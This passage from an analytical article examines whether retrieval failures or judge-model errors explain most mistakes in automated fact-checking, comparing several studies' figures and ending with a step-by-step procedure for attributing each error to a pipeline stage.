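3. The gap accounts for most of the judges' errors.
4. Improving the search will therefore help more than replacing the judge.

The first step is mostly right. Whether the other three are right depends on the dataset and the model, and in several cases the researchers' own figures contradict them.

### Swapping in the reference evidence

When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the documents TF-IDF had found with the annotators' evidence, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points. The table also estimates the share of each model's errors that this removed. The estimate is approximate because it divides the gain by the model's error rate with BM25 evidence, the closest published figure.

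| Dataset | Llama 8B, gain in points | Share of errors removed | Llama 70B, gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 16 | 34% | 14 | 48% |
| SciFact | 19 | 35% | 18 | 34% |
| ClimateCheck | 14 | 19% | 15 | 23% |
| ClimateFEVER | 20 | 35% | 22 | 39% |

More than half of the errors remain in every case, so the third step fails for these models. The step holds for Claude Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC, where reference evidence cut the errors on a sample of 63 claims from 39 to 8. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, reference evidence cut the errors only from 22 to 16.

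The fourth step also has mixed support. On AVeriTeC, replacing the 8B model with the 70B model while keeping the same BM25 evidence raised accuracy by 18 points, slightly more than giving the 8B model reference evidence did. On the other three datasets, the larger model added only 1 to 6 points, less than reference evidence did. Developers can already use a larger model, but they can't get the full gain from reference evidence because no retriever finds all of it.

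If missed evidence caused most of the errors, the swap should help most on datasets where the search misses the most evidence. ClimateFEVER fits this prediction. It had the largest gains, and TF-IDF's top five results held only 14% of the two to five passages its claims typically need. But the gains on ClimateCheck were smaller than on SciFact, even though TF-IDF's top five held only 8% of ClimateCheck's evidence, compared with 22% of SciFact's.

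Collection size doesn't matter once a model has been given the correct abstract, so the researchers can't be right to suggest that ClimateCheck's large collection limits coverage even with reference evidence. Their other suggestion, that a formal abstract gives a model limited help with an informal post, is more plausible. By the same rough estimate, the Llama models scored about 42% and 50% on ClimateCheck with reference evidence, and 53% and 54% with no evidence.

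### Missing evidence or distracting text

The swap adds the right evidence and removes whatever the search returned. The experiment with Claude helps to separate these two changes because it includes a run with no evidence. The table gives the number of correct verdicts.

| What Claude received | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and TF-IDF passages | 24 | 33 |
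| Claim only | 51 | 38 |
| Claim and reference evidence | 55 | 39 |

On AVeriTeC, the full swap gained 31 correct verdicts. Removing the retrieved passages would have gained 27 of them without finding any new evidence. On ClimateCheck, the full swap gained six correct verdicts, and removing the retrieved passages would have gained five of them.

Retrieval certainly caused the 49-point gap on AVeriTeC, mostly by supplying bad passages. Usmanova and colleagues read the gap as proof that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model, but a developer could prevent much of it by filtering the results or letting the judge ignore bad passages. Finding the missing evidence would have added little here, though it would probably matter more for new claims, which Claude couldn't recall from training.

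*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found the opposite pattern for biomedical claims. Language models that returned only a label had an average F1 of 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with articles retrieved from PubMed (a database of medical research), and 0.648 with reference evidence. The retrieved articles did these models almost no harm, so nearly all the gain from reference evidence came from the evidence itself. The second step of the argument is therefore sound for these models, but mostly wrong for Claude on AVeriTeC.

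### What reference evidence can give away

Reference evidence may also make the judge's job easier than any real search could. For AVeriTeC, Usmanova and colleagues joined the annotators' questions and answers into one text. Pavlíček and colleagues warn that such answers can state the fact-checker's conclusion. For the Tarn Head claim, an annotator might have written, "No, the lighthouse still had a keeper until 1991." That answer contains part of the judgement the judge is supposed to make, and no retriever could find it because the harbour trust's page isn't worded that way.

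Claims whose correct label is "not enough information" have no reference evidence, because the researchers took that evidence from passages that annotators had marked as supporting or refuting a claim. If the models had received an empty evidence field for these claims, the empty field would have revealed the answer.

Using TF-IDF also makes the gap look larger than it would be for a good checker. On SciFact, AIC CTU's top five results contained more than three times as much of the reference evidence as TF-IDF's. Switching to a better existing retriever may therefore be enough to achieve much of the possible improvement on SciFact. SANCTUARY, which searches for its own evidence, classified 70% of SciFact claims correctly, compared with roughly 65% for either Llama model with reference evidence. SANCTUARY also uses a different judge, so its higher accuracy may not be due entirely to its retriever.

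Reference evidence doesn't guarantee the best result. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested whether models can assess the risk of bias in clinical trials. One model was right 61.4% of the time with the sentences experts had marked and 64.2% with retrieved text, possibly because the isolated sentences left out context. The difference comes from a single run and is small enough to be noise. Still, missing context would be a problem for a judge given only "the last keeper moved ashore that autumn", which doesn't name the lighthouse or the year.

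### Reading errors one at a time

Researchers can read the wrong verdicts and decide what caused each one, instead of changing the evidence. Xie and colleagues did this for 135 errors made by FIRE, their checker that searches only when its model's confidence is low.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Faulty data: unclear claims, text that wasn't a claim, wrong labels | 44 |
| Insufficient or inaccurate outside evidence | 30 |
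| Faulty reasoning | 26 |
| Wrong facts in the model's memory | 16 |
| Debatable claims | 15 |
| Claims needing expert scientific knowledge | 4 |

Errors involving outside evidence make up 22% of all errors. But the total includes 44 faulty items that no search could have fixed, such as wrong labels and a "claim" that consisted only of the name Elvis Presley. Excluding these items raises the share to 33% (30 of 91), and excluding the debatable claims as well raises it to 39%.

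The category of 30 mixes three situations. In some cases, the model reasoned without outside evidence and reached a wrong answer. In others, the evidence covered only part of a long claim. In the rest, the evidence was inaccurate, such as a page giving more than 430 mammal species in the Amazon when the correct number was 427. The first two could be retrieval misses, but in the third the search found a page that was wrong. The researchers don't say how many cases belong to each.

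The count could also be too low, because some of the 16 memory errors may have happened when FIRE answered without searching. If a search would have found the right fact in all 16 cases, missing evidence could account for as many as 46 of the 91 errors. The researchers also excluded claims that annotators had labelled "not supported" in one dataset, BingCheck, and these may have included some of the claims whose evidence was hardest to find.

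*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, includes a manual review of 150 errors, 30 from each of five models. In 54 of them (36%), the model did not receive the supporting passage. In 83 (55%), the model had the right passage but did not label the claim as supported because the passage didn't repeat a small detail, such as an exact count, word for word.

When a model judges evidence too strictly, it reports that the evidence is insufficient, so the error is easy to mistake for a retrieval failure. Xie and colleagues found eight such cases, including one in which a model treated "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different games. On two other parts of *Peerify*, where the evidence was scattered through a paper, giving the models the whole paper didn't improve accuracy.

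A study of question answering attributed a much larger share of errors to search. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) labelled 377 wrong answers to questions about material such as company reports, court judgments and medical records. They assigned 43% to retrieval, 20% to the way the system had split documents into passages, 12% to reranking, and the remaining 25% to the model that wrote the answer. In one splitting error, the retriever missed a passage explaining why "the country" has so many typhoons because the passage didn't name the Philippines.

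Leung and colleagues then changed how the system split documents and gave the model more passages, and wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. By their automatic labels, errors from the stages before the answer fell from 560 to 246, while errors in writing the answer rose slightly, from 272 to 288. This is good evidence that missing passages were causing wrong answers. Search may have mattered so much because models are unlikely to know these private-looking records from training.

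### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues recorded, for every claim, whether the reference evidence reached the judge. In their small collections, where almost any search succeeds, the checker made 62 errors on claims with reference evidence. The judge had all of the reference evidence in 56 of these cases. Selection had dropped part of it in two, and the remaining four were technical failures.

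That 90% shows how many errors a near-perfect search would leave, but not how often real checkers miss evidence. The checker was still wrong on 27% of the claims with evidence, and on 35% of the AVeriTeC claims.

Of the 56 errors, 33 were "not enough information" verdicts on claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The judge abstained in 15 of these. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the system's validation rules changed to "not enough information".

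The Labor Day claim is one of the 18. The judge worked out that the claim was false but entered "supported", which a validation rule changed to "not enough information". The claim would count as a success for retrieval and a failure for accuracy, but neither score would show where the mistake happened.

Four more of the 18 followed the same pattern, and in all five the judge's reasoning had reached the correct answer. A rule that took the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have corrected all five. When the researchers tested ten judges on another set of packets, eight made this kind of error at least once, so it isn't limited to one small model.

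Another rule caused eight of the 18. It looks for words such as "said" or "declared" and asks a model to check whether the evidence shows who said what. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about when officials had "declared" Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" also triggered the rule, which treated "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the validation rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Without a record of the verdicts before validation, these losses would have looked like cases where the judge needed more evidence.

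When the judge abstained on its own, it often required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For example, it did not treat a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. In another case, the judge had two counts but didn't divide one by the other to check a percentage. Another search would not have supplied what was missing in either case. The researchers used Claude to sort these cases and didn't have people check the categories, so the examples are more reliable than any count of them.

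### Why accuracy fell with the full collections

When the same checker searched the full collections, its accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Only the collection had changed, but the breakdown by type of claim points to an explanation other than the bottleneck argument for the drops on the two Wikipedia datasets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0.

| Correct verdicts | Small collections | Full collections |
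|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims with evidence (128) | 101 | 101 |
| Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" (65) | 49 | 14 |
| AVeriTeC claims labelled refuted (66) | 42 | 20 |
| AVeriTeC claims labelled supported (21) | 17 | 14 |

On Wikipedia, the whole loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues found that the judge gave firm verdicts on most of these claims when given related pages. Those errors can't come from missing the reference evidence, because these claims have none.

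The search missed more evidence in the full collections, where the judge received complete reference evidence for 109 of the 128 Wikipedia claims, compared with 127 in the small collections. The number of correct verdicts on these claims stayed the same, perhaps because the judge used other evidence or could answer without any. Gains on some claims may also have offset losses on others. The word-matching search delivered complete evidence for 11 fewer FEVER claims than the hybrid search, but its accuracy on FEVER was four points higher.

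The published counts also show that missing reference evidence can account for at most 13 of the checker's 78 errors on Wikipedia claims, or one in six. Only 27 of the 78 were on claims with evidence. Across all three datasets, 20 errors in the full collections occurred with complete evidence in the packet. At most six of those were on AVeriTeC claims, because only six AVeriTeC packets were complete, so at least 14 were on Wikipedia claims. Subtracting those 14 from the 27 leaves at most 13 errors that missing evidence could explain.

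AVeriTeC is different because the loss fell mainly on claims with a firm verdict, and the evidence was rarely retrieved. But the evidence the judge read also changed form, from the annotators' answers in the small collections to raw page text in the full ones.

Gaps in the archive alone don't seem to explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 33 points on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, and by 25 points on the 60 claims with at least one page missing. The checker still got 23 of those 60 claims right. Some combination of poor ranking and harder text must have hurt the first group, but the experiment can't separate the two. A test that could would give the judge the decisive passages from the archived pages and compare its verdicts with those based on the annotators' answers.

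These results also show that missing evidence doesn't always cause the error it accompanies. In at least 55 of the 63 AVeriTeC errors that the researchers could trace, the packet didn't include every cited page. Attributing each error to the first failure would therefore assign almost 90% of them to the search or the archive. But with the annotators' answers, the checker made only 29 fewer errors overall, a 45% reduction from 64. The judge would probably have failed in many of the other cases even with good evidence.

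### Why the estimates differ

The estimates of how many errors involve missing evidence range from 3% to 76%.

| Errors examined | What counts as missing evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlíček and colleagues, small collections (62) | Reference evidence that didn't reach the judge | 3% |
| Xie and colleagues, all errors (135) | Insufficient or inaccurate outside evidence | 22% |
| Xie and colleagues, without faulty data (91) | The same | 33% |
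| Pavlíček and colleagues, full collections (90) | Evidence in the collection that didn't reach the judge | 34% |
| *Peerify* (150) | Supporting passage not retrieved | 36% |
| Leung and colleagues (377) | Evidence lost in splitting, retrieval or reranking | 75% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, full collections (90) | As above, plus pages missing from the archive | 76% |

Counting pages missing from the archive as retrieval failures raises retrieval's share of the same 90 errors from 34% to 76%. The definition of a retrieval miss used so far excludes these pages. Three of the estimates are close to one third, but they count such different things that this is probably a coincidence.

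Pavlíček and colleagues attribute the gap between the 3% and the higher figures to collection size, but size alone isn't a reliable guide. Searching all of Wikipedia barely affected verdicts on claims with evidence, while searching AVeriTeC's much smaller collections made verdicts much worse.

The type of claim probably matters more. A model may judge a simple FEVER claim correctly from its training alone, while ClimateFEVER claims need several passages, so a search has more chances to miss one. The share of claims labelled "not enough information" also affects the result. About a third of the Wikipedia claims had that label, and without them accuracy wouldn't have fallen.

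A weak retriever produces more misses. Usmanova and colleagues measured their gains against TF-IDF, while Pavlíček and colleagues used hybrid search with a reranker. But the benefit of a better retriever also depends on the rest of the system. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Martin and colleagues) compared 15 retrieval setups in systems that write reports. In a system that searched once, setups that retrieved more of the needed information also tended to include more of it in the report (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). In a system that kept searching and revising, the correlation was only 0.29, which could easily be chance with 15 setups. The second system didn't write consistently better reports, so the weak correlation doesn't mean that repeated searching solved the problem.

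Label noise affects nearly all these figures. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models classify 40 errors, and both marked 38% of them as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. Of the errors that Xie and colleagues read, 44% were faulty or debatable items. If a developer leaves such cases in the total, the shares of errors attributed to the search and to the judge will both be too low.

### Assigning an error to a stage

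A developer can use the steps below to sort a checker's errors if the system saves its search results, the packet and the judge's original reply.

1. Check the claim and its label. Set the case aside if the claim is unclear or the label is wrong.
2. Read the packet and decide whether anything in it settles the claim, including passages that annotators never marked. If something does, skip to step 5.
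3. Look for the evidence in the collection by hand. If it isn't there, the cause is a gap in the collection, and "not enough information" may be the best available verdict.
4. If the evidence is there, find where the checker lost it. If it never entered the candidate pool, try a query written by a person. Success points to the original query, and failure points to the retriever. If the evidence was in the pool but not in the packet, the cause is selection, a cut-off extract or a page that the model didn't open. For a claim with several hops, trace each missing passage separately.
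5. If the evidence reached the judge, compare its original verdict with the final one. If the original was right, a later rule caused the error. Otherwise the judge did.
6. For every miss, add the lost passage to the packet and run the judge again. If the verdict is still wrong, fixing the search alone would not have corrected it.

The Labor Day claim goes from step 2 to step 5, where the judge's reply shows that the entry in the verdict field is wrong. For the Tarn Head claim, suppose the harbour trust's page is in the pool but not in the packet. Step 4 then traces the error to selection. If the judge still abstains in step 6 because "went automatic" doesn't literally say that the keeper left, the developer has to fix both the selection and the judge's overly literal reading.

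Step 6 should keep the other passages in the packet at first. Removing them at the same time would mix the effect of the missing evidence with that of distracting text, as the swap by Usmanova and colleagues did. A second version without the other passages can then measure the distraction. Each version needs several runs, because the judge used by Pavlíček and colleagues sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input.

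Sorting thousands of errors by hand is impractical, but automatic sorting is still unreliable. Leung and colleagues had people assign each error to the earliest stage that failed. Their automatic method works backwards and assigns an error to the answering model whenever enough of the reference evidence reached it. The human and automatic labels matched for only 58% of the errors. The automatic method assigned 32% of errors to the answering model, while people assigned 25% to it. People had assigned 40 of the automatic method's answering-model errors to retrieval. A developer who uses such a tool should check a sample by hand before deciding which stage to improve.
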